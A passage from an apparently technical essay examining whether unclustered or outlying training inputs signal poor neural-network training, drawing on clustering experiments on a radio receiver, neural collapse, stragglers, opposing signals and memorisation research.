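With the recommended settings, 59–97% of the simulated signals were unclustered, and the share rose with the number of signals, even though a larger sample fills in sparse regions. Under the leaf rule, any chance clump of five signals can become a tip of the tree, and a larger sample contains more clumps within clumps, so the tips stay small as the data set grows. In one layer, the 101 selected clusters held about ten signals each, out of 40,000.

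The table gives the share of those 40,000 signals that were unclustered in that layer. "Old" is the preparation of Bäuerle and colleagues, and "new" is that of Tuononen and colleagues. The percentages follow from the counts in their appendix.

| Minimum cluster size | Old, leaf | Old, excess of mass | New, leaf | New, excess of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.9% | 1.8% | 93.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 4.0% | 97.9% | 17.2% |
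| 7 | 98.1% | 27.5% | 98.8% | 55.3% |
| 11 | 98.5% | 22.3% | 99.0% | 46.4% |
| 13 | 98.4% | 93.7% | 99.1% | 46.5% |
| 19 | 97.0% | 93.3% | 99.6% | 48.0% |

All these figures come from the same network, layer and signals. With the old preparation and a minimum cluster size of five, either 4% or 97% of the signals are unclustered, depending only on the selection rule. Under excess of mass, raising the minimum from 11 to 13 increases the share from 22% to 94%. Tuononen and colleagues describe their preparation as generally more stable. It avoids that jump, but in this layer its unclustered share still rises from 1% to 55% between minimum sizes of three and seven.

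The layer matters as much as the settings. With the old preparation, excess of mass and a minimum of three, 0.1% of the signals were unclustered in a middle block of the receiver, which had two clusters, and 77% were unclustered in the last block, which had 1,287. Under the leaf rule in the table's layer, raising the minimum from three to seven cut the clusters from 585 to 43 but increased the unclustered share. More clusters can therefore go with either more or fewer unclustered inputs, so even if better learning explained the extra patterns in ResNet50 V2, one couldn't infer that it had fewer ungrouped images.

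The raw activations of the last block, without pooling or scaling, remained entirely unclustered at all nine minimum sizes. Tuononen and colleagues suspect the number of dimensions, since a single block can produce tens of thousands of activations per signal. As with the ten points and *m* = 4, a result of 100% need not mean that every signal is far from the others. (For one earlier layer, the program had produced nothing after 341 hours.)

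They also tried compressing the activations before clustering with UMAP, a program that maps points into fewer dimensions while mostly keeping neighbours together. With one choice of settings, compression to five dimensions left 39 signals unclustered and compression to ten left 23,148.

Clusters can be harder to interpret even when fewer signals are left unclustered. In the last block, UMAP increased the number of clustered signals from about 19,000 to 24,000. The 19,000 had formed 139 clusters, some of them at the low and high ends of the signal-to-noise ratio, but the 24,000 formed 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Tuononen and colleagues suspect that UMAP had split continuous regions.

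### A representation without groups

The 4% in the table is less good than it looks, because one cluster contains 38,373 signals and the other two contain seven and six. The signal-to-noise ratios in the large cluster average 7.5 decibels with a standard deviation of 10.1, the same as for an even spread from −10 to 25 decibels, which is how the simulation drew them. The large cluster is therefore just the data set minus a few signals. It contains both easy signals and nearly hopeless ones, and the receiver got an average of 30% of its transmitted symbols wrong before error correction.

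The signals form a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio, as the two-dimensional maps had suggested. The maps alone would be weak evidence because they were made with UMAP, but the fault Tuononen and colleagues suspect in UMAP is splitting continuous regions, which would not produce an unbroken band. The same ordering appeared in maps of the raw activations, so the pooling and scaling did not create it. Their measure of how compact and well separated the clusters are, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.06 for the old preparation and 0.01 for the new one.

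A band like this explains the extreme results under both rules, so neither 97% nor 4% measures how many signals are unusual. If the density changes only gradually along the band, there are no gaps at which to divide it. The leaf rule then picks out small accidental clumps and leaves nearly everything else as noise, while excess of mass can put almost the whole band in one cluster.

In an earlier master's thesis from the same project, *Learned layer-level concepts in the machine learning model on the physical layer*, Vu interpreted the groups more literally. He or she concluded that signal-to-noise ratio characterised the most prominent concepts in the receiver, and that the evidence did not establish the user's speed as a key concept. The two accounts are compatible on what the layer responds to. However, any short piece cut from the band would have a typical signal-to-noise ratio, so finding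 such groups doesn't show that there are natural divisions between them.

The receiver is probably not the only good network without separate groups. A network that estimates people's ages from photographs should also have a continuous band. If it works well, it should place 30-year-olds between 29-year-olds and 31-year-olds rather than in their own cluster. For tasks like these, a high share of unclustered inputs is no reason to suspect the training. It would be more surprising in a classifier with ten distinct classes, though the settings could still be the cause.

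### Counting unfamiliar signals

The count is more useful when the clusters stay fixed and only the inputs change, as in the comparison of familiar and unfamiliar signals by Tuononen and colleagues. They used excess of mass and a minimum size of five. The unfamiliar signals had a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds, compared with 10 to 300 in the receiver's training. (Delay spread measures how far apart in time a signal's echoes arrive.)

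| Share inside a cluster | Old preparation | New preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Signals used to form the clusters | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| New signals from familiar conditions | 91.8% | 79.0% |
| New signals with long delays | 15.6% | almost none (two signals) |

With either preparation, the large difference between the last two rows is a sign that the signals have changed. The difference appears even though the clusters are nearly meaningless as concepts, because an outline around the whole band is enough to reveal points that lie off it. This is somewhat surprising, because when Tuononen and colleagues trained a second network to read the delay spread from the receiver's activations, its predictions were mostly near the average. The layer seems to carry little usable information about delays in the normal range, yet signals with very long delays still land elsewhere.

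They say the new preparation's results suggest "better generalization". That can only refer to the clustering, because the receiver was the same in both columns. Whether the new preparation makes a better alarm depends on how common unfamiliar signals are. With the new preparation, about 21% of ordinary signals would fall outside the clusters, so if unfamiliar signals made up 1% of the total, fewer than 5% of the alarms would be correct. With the old preparation, about 9% of the alarms would be correct, but some unfamiliar signals would be missed. The test also covered only one kind of change.

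None of these experiments compared a well-trained network with a badly trained copy of it. Tuononen and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not analyse how the results vary with the network's initial weights or the stability of its training. Even an untrained copy would be a useful comparison, because clusters can exist without training. In *Part 1*, a forum post on whether the tokens (words or pieces of words) inside language models gather into clusters, HDBSCAN and two other measures detected clusters in every model, and the untrained models clustered faster than the trained ones. This is weak evidence about whole inputs, because the post tracks tokens through the layers of a model. But if random weights can also produce clusters, a low share of unclustered inputs does not prove that a network was trained well.

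## How training gathers inputs into class clusters

Random weights may produce some clusters, but training produces much tighter ones. In many classifiers, it draws the training images of each class together until their representations nearly coincide. This can happen even when the network cannot classify new images correctly, so a shortage of outlying inputs does not prove that the network generalizes.

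### The pull on one image

Most classifiers learn by lowering the cross-entropy loss. Write *h* for an image's representation in the penultimate layer. The final layer has a weight vector w_c and a constant b_c for each class, and computes the score z_c = w_c·h + b_c. The scores become probabilities, and the loss is small when the correct class *y* has a high probability:

p_c = e^(z_c) / (the sum over all classes *j* of e^(z_j))

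loss = −log p_y

Differentiating the loss shows which way *h* would have to move to reduce it fastest:

pull on *h* = the sum over the wrong classes *c* of p_c (w_y − w_c)

Training thus pulls all images of a class towards the same vector, w_y, and away from the vectors of the classes that the network confuses them with. The same training step also moves w_y towards the images.

Suppose there are two classes, with w_A = (1, 0), w_B = (−1, 0) and no constant terms. For a class A image at (2, 0), the network gives class B a probability of 1.8%, and the pull is 0.036 to the right. For a class A image at (−0.5, 0), on the wrong side of the boundary, the probability of B is 73% and the pull is 1.46 to the right, about 40 times as strong, so the second image moves faster and the gap between them narrows.

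The loss pulls an image at (2, 3) the same way as one at (2, 0), and it doesn't pull the image back toward zero along the second axis. Weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, does that indirectly, because smaller weights produce smaller representations.

In a real network, all images share the same weights, so a training step that moves the representation of one handwritten 4 also moves those of similar 4s. An unusual 4 is less like the others, so training on them does less to move it toward their cluster.

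### What stays scattered when training stops early

According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), the clusters begin to tighten before the training error reaches zero and continue to tighten long afterwards. If training stops early, the scattered images will include many that the network still misclassifies. Some of these are called stragglers, images that are still misclassified when most of their class has gathered.

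Early stopping can also leave images with different labels grouped together. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two, which gave 20 labels, and trained a ResNet-18 on them. The representations first converged towards ten groups, one for each original class, and separated into 20 only later in training. If training had stopped at the earlier stage, the representations would not have distinguished the two labels in each group, but a distance detector would have found little wrong with them.

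### Neural collapse

What happens if training goes on long after the network classifies practically every training image correctly? Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tried this with three architectures on seven image collections, training for 300 or 350 epochs. They found that four things happen together, and named the combination neural collapse:

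1. The representations of each class converge on their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With *C* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), so the angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
3. The final layer's weight vectors line up with the class means.
4. The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest. (In the notation used earlier, Λ for the penultimate layer goes to zero.)

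The first property matters most for outlying inputs. To measure it, Papyan and colleagues compare the spread within classes with the spread between them. Let Σ_W be the within-class covariance, which is the Σ of the Mahalanobis distance, and let μ_G be the mean of all the training representations. With equally large classes,

Σ_B = (1/C) × the sum over *c* of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

variability = (1/C) × trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

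where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and † marks the pseudo-inverse.

In the earlier worked example, the class means were (0, 0) and (10, 0) and Σ_W was diag(4, 0.25). Here Σ_B is diag(25, 0), so the variability is (4/25)/2 = 0.08. In the worse network, with the second mean at (4, 0), it is (4/4)/2 = 0.5. The measure therefore distinguishes two networks that a calibrated count of outlying points could not. But it excludes spread along the second axis, because the class means don't differ there. The point (0, 2), which was outlying because of its position on that axis, adds nothing to the variability.

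### An average can hide outliers

Even in the directions that it covers, the variability is an average, and very different clusters can have the same average. Suppose 99% of a class's points lie at distance 0.1 from the mean and 1% at distance 3. Their mean squared distance is

0.99 × 0.1² + 0.01 × 3² = 0.0999

If instead all the points lay at distance 0.316, the mean squared distance would still be 0.316², or 0.0999. In the first class, though, a few points are 30 times as far out as the rest.

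The average does limit how many points can be far away. If the mean squared distance is 0.0999, at most 1.1% of the points can lie at distance 3 or beyond, and if it goes to zero, no outlying training points remain at any fixed distance. But an average that levels off above zero is hard to interpret. If the 99% in the first class contracted to a distance of 0.01, the average would only fall from 0.0999 to 0.0901, because the distant 1% account for nearly all of it.

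### Collapse without anything to learn

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, explain why collapse is so common. They assume that the network is flexible enough to put each training image wherever the loss favours, so they treat the representations as free variables. Training then minimises

average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

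where *W* contains the final layer's weight vectors, *H* all the representations and *b* the constants, and the λs set the strength of weight decay.

With *W* and *b* fixed, every image of a class has the same loss as a function of its own *h*. That function is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so all the images of the class end up there, which is the first property of collapse. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, with equally large classes and more units than classes, only fully collapsed arrangements minimise the whole expression, and that a downhill direction leads away from every other stationary point. In their experiments with a ResNet-18, three quite different optimisers all led to collapse, so one couldn't tell from collapse which of the three was the best choice.

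This argument requires only labels and a sufficiently flexible network, and doesn't depend on the images, so collapse should occur even if the labels are unrelated to the images. Zhu and colleagues report that collapse still occurred in large networks trained on randomly generated labels.

Training on random labels is the clearest counterexample to the idea that tight clusters show good generalisation. With ten equally likely random labels, expected accuracy on new images is no more than 10%, however tightly the training images cluster. The 20-label experiment by Yang and colleagues is a milder case. They randomly assigned each image to one of two halves of its class, and the network still eventually separated the halves.

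(Random labels don't make the training suboptimal in the sense used here, since no other optimiser or duration would do better on new images. The counterexample concerns generalisation.)

### From tight clusters to good generalisation

Papyan and colleagues nevertheless list better generalisation among the benefits of neural collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as a structure that can improve generalisation.

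The original evidence compares test accuracy at the first epoch with practically no training errors and at the last epoch. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of architecture and data set, with a median gain over all 21 of 0.35 percentage points. It fell in the other three, most of all for a DenseNet on ImageNet, from 65.0% to 62.4%, although Papyan and colleagues report that the clusters kept contracting. They also chose the learning rate that gave the best test result at the last epoch, which favours that epoch. Even a consistent gain would not show that tighter clusters caused it, because longer training could have helped in other ways.

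Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) make the more careful claim in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* that collapse helps the whole classifier generalise if the layers that produce the representations generalise. Those layers must place a new 4 near the training 4s, and a tight training cluster doesn't guarantee that they will.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, make this gap precise by distinguishing three kinds of collapse:

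- Train collapse: with enough training, all the training images of a class reach the same point.
- Weak test collapse: every new image reaches one of those few points, though perhaps the wrong one.
- Strong test collapse: every new image reaches the point of its most probable class.

Strong test collapse would guarantee good performance, but Hui and colleagues consider it impossible in practice. Their definition requires it to occur for training sets of every size, so a network trained on ten images would have to classify as well as any classifier could. The other two kinds don't guarantee good performance, because one can construct networks that have them and still classify new images at random.

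In their experiments, Hui and colleagues trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks on five image collections and measured

spread = (mean squared distance to the image's class mean) / (mean squared distance of the class means from the overall mean)

The spread of the training images went towards zero for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but VGG networks kept some spread on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another set of photographs. An average can't show whether that remaining spread came from a few outlying images or from loose clusters overall. Test images kept a substantial spread in every combination of network and dataset.

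Galanti, György and Hutter reported in 2021 that collapse carries over to test images and even to new classes. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hui and colleagues use the term "collapse" only if the spread vanishes with longer training on a fixed number of images, and they say the earlier results don't show that.

Hui and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, the training clusters became looser, the test clusters became tighter, and the network generalised better. Ranking these networks by the tightness of their training clusters would therefore have reversed their order of generalisation. As they acknowledge, this is partly because training stops at a finite time, as it always does in practice. They expect the training spread to reach zero eventually for every set size.

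### Structure inside a collapsed class

Collapse can also make it harder for a network to learn finer distinctions later. Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10, saved copies during training, and retrained each copy to recognise eight individual classes. The copies with tighter clusters did worse. If every animal had exactly the same representation, the later layers could not distinguish a frog from a horse.

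Real clusters seem to stop short of complete collapse. Yang and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. By the usual measures, its representations collapsed into five clusters. But within each cluster, the two original classes still formed separate groups, even after 1,000 epochs.

To test how much information remained, they mapped each cluster into two dimensions, split it into two groups without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. The classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained with all ten labels. However, they needed to know that each cluster contained two classes, and they matched groups to class names to maximize accuracy. The effect appeared in ResNets and DenseNets but not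 in VGG networks.

The differences that survive within a cluster depend on the images. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, but both stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. A collapsed cluster therefore still has structure, and whether it contains outlying images depends on the scale. Compared with the gaps between classes, the distances within a cluster may be too small for any image to count as outlying. But the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor divide by the local spread, so they can still find images that are far from the rest of the cluster relative to that spread.

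### Better networks can have more structure within classes

If tight clusters were a sign of quality, networks that keep the members of a class apart should generalise worse. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, found the opposite in more than 500 networks, most of which classified nearly all their training images correctly. They varied eight settings, including the learning rate, the optimiser and the depth, and measured in four ways how strongly each network distinguished images within a class. The simplest measure uses, for each neuron *n* and class *c*,

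ratio = (standard deviation of *n* over the images of class *c*) / (standard deviation of *n* over all training images)

and averages the highest ratios. A high value means that some neurons respond very differently to members of the same class.

Each measure was compared with test accuracy across networks that differed in one setting at a time. A score of 1 means the network with more structure within its classes always generalised better, and 0 means no relation. Averaged over the settings, the scores were between 0.70 and 0.84. This doesn't prove that the structure causes good generalisation. Data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, always went with more structure and higher accuracy, and it might produce both independently.

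This is consistent with neural collapse, because the measures draw on neurons from the whole network, and the two based on variance fell sharply in the penultimate layer, where collapse is strongest. A class can also vary widely because it has several dense groups, so the result doesn't show that outlying images are good for a network. Each neuron seems to specialise in some of these groups. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (Carbonnelle, 2022) reports a "winner-take-most" mechanism in networks trained on artificial data with known groups. Training increased a neuron's input for the groups of a class that already activated it most and decreased it for those that activated it least.

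### Recent experiments that prevent collapse

Researchers have since reported forms of collapse under squared-error loss, in language models and in regression, as *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) describes. The most direct way to test whether collapse contributes to generalisation is to prevent it and see whether the network generalises less well.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their measure of clustering adds up, over all pairs of classes, the spread of the two classes relative to the squared distance between their means:

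NCC = the sum over pairs *c* ≠ *c′* of (V_c + V_c′) / (2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²)

where V_c is the sum of the squared distances of class *c* from its mean. They subtracted a multiple of NCC from the loss, so that training rewarded loose clusters. After a brief drop, NCC rose for the rest of the training, and the angles between the class means moved far from those of a collapsed network. Training and validation accuracy stayed the same as without the penalty. (NCC is another average, so the experiment doesn't tell us how many individual images were outlying.)

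They also studied grokking in a small transformer learning modular arithmetic. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and begins to generalise only much later. The clusters began to tighten during memorisation, while the network still failed on new problems, and tightened sharply once it began to generalise.

Han and colleagues think flatness matters more than collapse for generalisation. A solution is flat if small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. When they trained a network away from flat solutions, its accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images stayed at about 60%, compared with about 78% at best. They also proved that, under idealised conditions, collapse leads to flatness. This would explain why collapse often accompanies good generalisation without being necessary for it.

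*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) reports that its indicator of generalisation works with or without collapse. That comparison is less controlled, because the standard network was trained on 50,000 images for 400 epochs, and the network trained to prevent collapse was trained on 40,000 images for 250 epochs.

According to Han and colleagues, Wu and Mondelli proved in 2025 that vanishing spread and zero test error can occur together in one idealised type of network. The proof doesn't establish that vanishing spread implies zero test error, and the random-label experiments rule out such an implication in general.

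### What few outlying training inputs imply

Even if every network with many outlying training inputs were badly trained, it would follow only that well-trained networks have few. Networks with few could still be badly trained or generalise poorly. Having few outlying training inputs would be good evidence of generalisation only if networks that generalise badly usually had many. But a large network can gather its training images into tight clusters whether or not it has learned anything that applies to new images.

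## Which training examples stay outlying, and why

When some images stay outside the clusters after training, the cause is often in the images or their labels. The label may be wrong, or the image may be ambiguous, rare or have a misleading feature, such as a clear blue sky behind a bird when most pictures with such a sky show aeroplanes. A better optimiser can change how much these causes matter, but it wouldn't remove any of them.

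### How a few images come to dominate training

In a two-class network, the pull on an image is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong class. Suppose this probability is 1% for the easy 98% of the training images and 90% for the difficult 2%. Averaged over the training set, the easy images contribute 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 to the pull and the difficult ones contribute 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. The difficult 2% therefore contribute about 65% of the total.

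Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer observed such a shift on artificial data in *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (2026). Each input contained one of 30 patterns plus random noise, and the patterns belonged to two classes. An input was difficult if its noise made it resemble the other class. By about the sixth epoch, the difficult inputs accounted for most of the loss. In some neurons they pushed clusters of ordinary inputs in the wrong direction, and other neurons compensated. But the difficult inputs were also useful, because a network trained on less noisy data, with fewer of them, reached an accuracy of only about 80%.

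### Stragglers

Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024), in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, followed the clusters through training in a much smaller network than those of the previous section. It had a single hidden layer of 20 units and learned to tell even digits from odd ones, using 8,192 MNIST images. After each epoch, they rescaled every hidden representation to length 1 and measured the distance between the two class means. They also measured the radius *R* of each class, which is equivalent to

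R² = (1/n) × the sum over the *n* images of the class of ‖z(x) − μ‖²

where z(x) is the rescaled representation and μ the mean of these over the class.

For the first 30 to 40 epochs, both classes contracted and moved apart. They then slowly expanded and their means drifted back towards each other, though they never returned to their positions before training. Neither the training error nor the test error changed unusually when the movement reversed.

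At that point the network still misclassified about 800 of the 8,192 images. These stragglers seem to cause the expansion. When Ciceri and colleagues removed them and trained again, the classes kept contracting, with no turning point in any run. Removing the same number of random images made no appreciable difference. This fits the arithmetic above. Once most images are on the correct side of the boundary, training pulls on them only weakly, and the weight changes that bring in the stragglers spread out the rest of the class.

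Mostly the same images lag behind in each training run. Two networks with different initial weights shared about 680 stragglers, or 85%, whereas two random sets of the same size would share about 70, or 9%. Ciceri and colleagues made the same comparison for images misclassified at other stages of training, and none of those sets was as stable.

The share of stragglers in a dataset is also stable. Ciceri and colleagues extrapolated to an unlimited supply of training images and estimated that stragglers make up about 4% of Fashion-MNIST, 11% of MNIST and 20% of KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. On MNIST, the share stayed between 11% and 13% for networks with two to eight layers and 10 to 80 units per layer. Changing the optimiser, learning rate or weight decay moved the turning point to a different epoch, but the share of stragglers, which equals the training error at that point,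 stayed about the same.

Ciceri and colleagues treat this share as a measure of how complex a data set is. But the share must also depend on the labels, because the task was always to separate even-numbered classes from odd-numbered ones. In Fashion-MNIST, the T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts all have even numbers, so the network never had to tell these similar garments apart. That probably explains why Fashion-MNIST has fewer stragglers than MNIST, even though it is harder when a network has to distinguish all ten classes.

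Removing the stragglers made the classes more compact, but it raised the error on ordinary test images much more than removing the same number of random images did. Tighter clusters went with worse generalisation, as in some of the experiments on neural collapse. But when Ciceri and colleagues added very strong noise to the test images, the network trained without stragglers made fewer errors than the original. They suggest that stragglers carry information about exactly where the boundary between classes lies, and that this information is of no use once noise has blurred the images.

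A straggler is a misclassified image and isn't necessarily outlying, so we can't infer the number of outlying inputs from the number of stragglers. The two groups do overlap, since stragglers were significantly further from the centre of their digit class than other images, and on a two-dimensional map they tended to lie near the boundaries between digits.

It's also unclear how far the pattern extends to larger networks. All these measurements come from the first hidden layer, and in some small convolutional networks the distance between the classes had a turning point but their radii didn't. Very large initial weights abolished the turning point even in the original kind of network. With random labels there was no expansion either, and the radii hardly changed. (The large networks of Zhu and colleagues did collapse on random labels, so 20 units may simply be too few to memorise them.)

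### Opposing signals

A misleading feature can affect training more strongly. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) gives the example of blue sky in CIFAR-10. Early in training, a network can't distinguish a bird from an aeroplane, but it responds strongly to a bright blue background. Most images with such a background show aeroplanes, so the network can lower its loss quickly by treating sky as evidence for "aeroplane". Images of aeroplanes in the sky then push the network to rely on the sky more, while images of birds in the sky push it to rely on the sky less. These opposing effects soon cancel.

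A simplified calculation shows why this balance doesn't last. Let *w* be how far the network's reliance on sky is from the balance point. Near that point, the loss is roughly (h/2)w², where *h* is its curvature. With learning rate η, one training step gives

new w = w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

If η is 0.1 and *h* is 5, each step halves *w*. But as the network amplifies the features it uses, including sky, small changes in how it uses them have larger effects, so *h* grows. When *h* reaches 21, each step multiplies *w* by −1.1, so it overshoots the balance point and ends up 10% further away on the other side. After 50 such steps, *w* is about 117 times as large. On one side of the balance point, the aeroplanes have a low loss and the birds a high one, and the reverse is true on the other.

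Rosenfeld and Risteski observed this in a ResNet-18 trained on the full training set at every step. As one group's loss rose, the other's fell, and the swings grew. They didn't show in the overall loss at first because the groups were small, but eventually the overall loss spiked. After a spike, either the network relies less on the sky or the weights jump to a quite different solution. Cars and trucks formed another such pair, since wheels and headlights can indicate either. With small random batches, as in ordinary training, the pattern was less regular but still visible.

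Rosenfeld and Risteski found these groups by selecting the training images whose loss had risen or fallen most in the last step and sorting them by eye. Their outliers are therefore images to which training is extremely sensitive, and a detector based on distance might select different ones. Two opposing groups also formed when a small network learned to fit a curve to evenly spaced points, although no point was unusual as an input. The particular groups changed with the architecture and the training settings, whereas the stragglers stayed much the same across networks.

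The learning rate influenced how strongly the network represented such features. Rosenfeld and Risteski fed the network a plain block of sky colour at various stages of training. The length of its representation grew rapidly at first, then slowly shrank as the oscillation made the network rely less on sky. In a second network, trained with a learning rate too small to cause oscillation, the representations of such features kept growing. The misleading feature therefore comes from the data, but the learning rate can affect how extreme images with that feature become.

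This is some of the better evidence that outlying inputs are a sign of poor training. Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that the missing oscillation could help explain why networks trained with very small learning rates generalise poorly, if features like sky do generalise worse than others. But they did not count outlying inputs or test whether the count correlates with error on new images.

### Several ways to be atypical

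If atypical images were mainly a by-product of one network's training, different ways of finding them should disagree. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, compared five measures of how well a data set represents an image:

- the smallest change to the pixels that makes the network change its answer
- how much the network's output for the image changes after further training on other images
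- how well several networks of different sizes agree on the image
- how confident those networks are on average
- how much noise one can add to the training steps before networks stop classifying the image correctly (such noise protects privacy by hiding the contribution of any single example)

None of these measures uses distances between representations. They correlated strongly with one another on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and gave much the same results for different architectures. In a study with 400 participants, the images people chose as the worst examples of a class tended to be ones the measures ranked as atypical. When 50 people looked at the same grids of nine images, 80% agreed on the worst image but only 27% on the best, compared with 11% by chance.

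Carlini and colleagues rejected two other measures as unreliable. The size of the loss gradient varied a lot between pretrained models, and the order in which a network learns its training images differed between architectures. The difference in learning order seems to conflict with the stable stragglers that Ciceri and colleagues found. Perhaps networks learn the same images late but in a different order, or perhaps the networks Ciceri and colleagues used were too similar to reveal a difference.

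The five measures disagree about some images, and the disagreements help to separate the causes. Some Fashion-MNIST images labelled "shirt" look like dresses or shorts. Networks confidently classify them as shirts, but a small change to the pixels or some noise in training is enough to undo this. Carlini and colleagues call such images memorised exceptions, and many of them are mislabelled or ambiguous. Other images fail only the noise test. These include all the MNIST 1s written with serifs, which are good examples of the digit in an uncommon style.

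### Why memorising rare examples can help

It may seem that a well-trained network should ignore oddities instead of memorising them. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, argue that memorising can be necessary for the best accuracy. The degree to which a network memorises training image *i* is

memorisation(i) = P(correct on *i*, if *i* is in the training set) − P(correct on *i*, if *i* is left out)

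where "correct" means matching the label that *i* has in the data set, and the probabilities are over the randomness in training.

A mislabelled image scores high because a network trained without it would usually predict the true class rather than the wrong label. An image of a tench under water also scores high if no other training image resembles it. Training can't reliably distinguish a labelling error from a rare but correctly labelled image when it has only a single example.

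Suppose, with invented numbers, that a source of images contains 5,000 rare kinds, each making up 1 in 50,000 images. Together they account for 10% of all images. In a training set of 50,000, each kind appears once on average, and about 63% of the kinds appear at least once. A network that memorises these examples and gives the same labels to new images that resemble them could correctly classify up to 6.3% of all test images, which it would otherwise have to guess. Memorising a mislabelled image reduces accuracy only on the few test images that resemble it.

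Feldman and Zhang found that networks memorise outliers and mislabelled examples, but also examples that significantly raise accuracy on similar-looking test images. They conclude that networks memorise apparently useless labels because people have tuned training procedures for accuracy on data with many rare kinds of example and few wrong labels.

Atypical images are less useful for training when they contain more errors. Carlini and colleagues trained networks on only 5,000 images at a time. On MNIST, the 5,000 least typical images gave the best accuracy, nearly 99%. On CIFAR-10, fairly typical images worked best, with those starting at the 60th percentile giving 77%. Many of the least typical images in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST were misleading, ambiguous or mislabelled, and about 10% of the first 5,000 were memorised exceptions. Giving 10% of the training images wrong labels lowered accuracy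 by about 10%, whichever group was used. When the researchers chose more than about 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, however, the least typical ones worked better.

(The effect of any one example can be tiny. Carlini and colleagues also left single images out of MNIST and found no measurable change in the predictions for individual test images. But MNIST may have few kinds that are rare enough for one example to matter.)

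Once a network has memorised an image, the image's representation may lie well inside the cluster for its label. So if fewer training images are outlying than before, the network may have learned some rare kinds of image, memorised wrong labels, or both.

### What people find when they inspect flagged images

In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) looked for training images with outlying representations in Inception V3, a pretrained ImageNet classifier. They found the directions in which the representations vary most, kept those with the most influence on the network's output, and flagged images with extreme values along them. These included a drawing of a weasel, which the network classified as a comic book, and a blurry safety pin, which it classified as a can opener. A picture of a shovel also contained a lawnmower,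 so two labels were correct. The network classified a close-up of two ants on wood as a cliff, a mistake a person might well make too.

These are examples of errors, but the network classified most flagged images correctly. Its reported accuracy was 90% on flagged training images, 93% on the others and 92% on images flagged using random directions.

The published figures don't quite fit together. Graziani and colleagues flagged 23% of the images, which they give as 0.2% of ImageNet's training set. They count 184 errors among the flagged images, which they give as 1.8% of the training set. Both percentages would fit a sample of about 10,000 images, since 23% of that is 2,300, or 0.2% of ImageNet's 1.28 million, and 184 is 1.8% of 10,000. *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports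 using close to that many, one image in a hundred, but the later version gives one in ten. However, 184 errors in 2,300 images would mean an accuracy of 92%, the same as for random directions.

The earlier version also tested 1,000 validation images and flagged 22% of them. The network classified 73% of the flagged images correctly and 78% of the rest. This difference of five percentage points could be chance, because its standard error is about three with only 220 flagged images.

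The link with errors is much stronger for images near the boundary between classes. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. For each of the two classes, they selected the 2,000 training images with scores closest to zero, which gave 3,839 different images. These were 2.4% of the 162,770 training images but contained 1,137 of the 2,063 training errors, or 55%. The error rate was 30% among the selected images and 0.6% among the others. (This selects for ambiguity, not for distance, so it doesn't show that outlying images are equally error-prone.)

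All four causes turned up in this small selection. A second model, which answers questions about pictures, gave answers that conflicted with the labels of 1,679 images (44%). Some of those labels may be correct, because the second model also makes mistakes and some hair colours are debatable. O'Mahony and colleagues set these images aside and sorted the others into three clusters. One contained images with strange lighting and other oddities, another contained hair between brown and blond, and the third contained blond people with short hair or other features that the network associated with men. Blond men made up only 0.9% of the training images, and the network had learned to treat a feminine appearance as evidence of blond hair.

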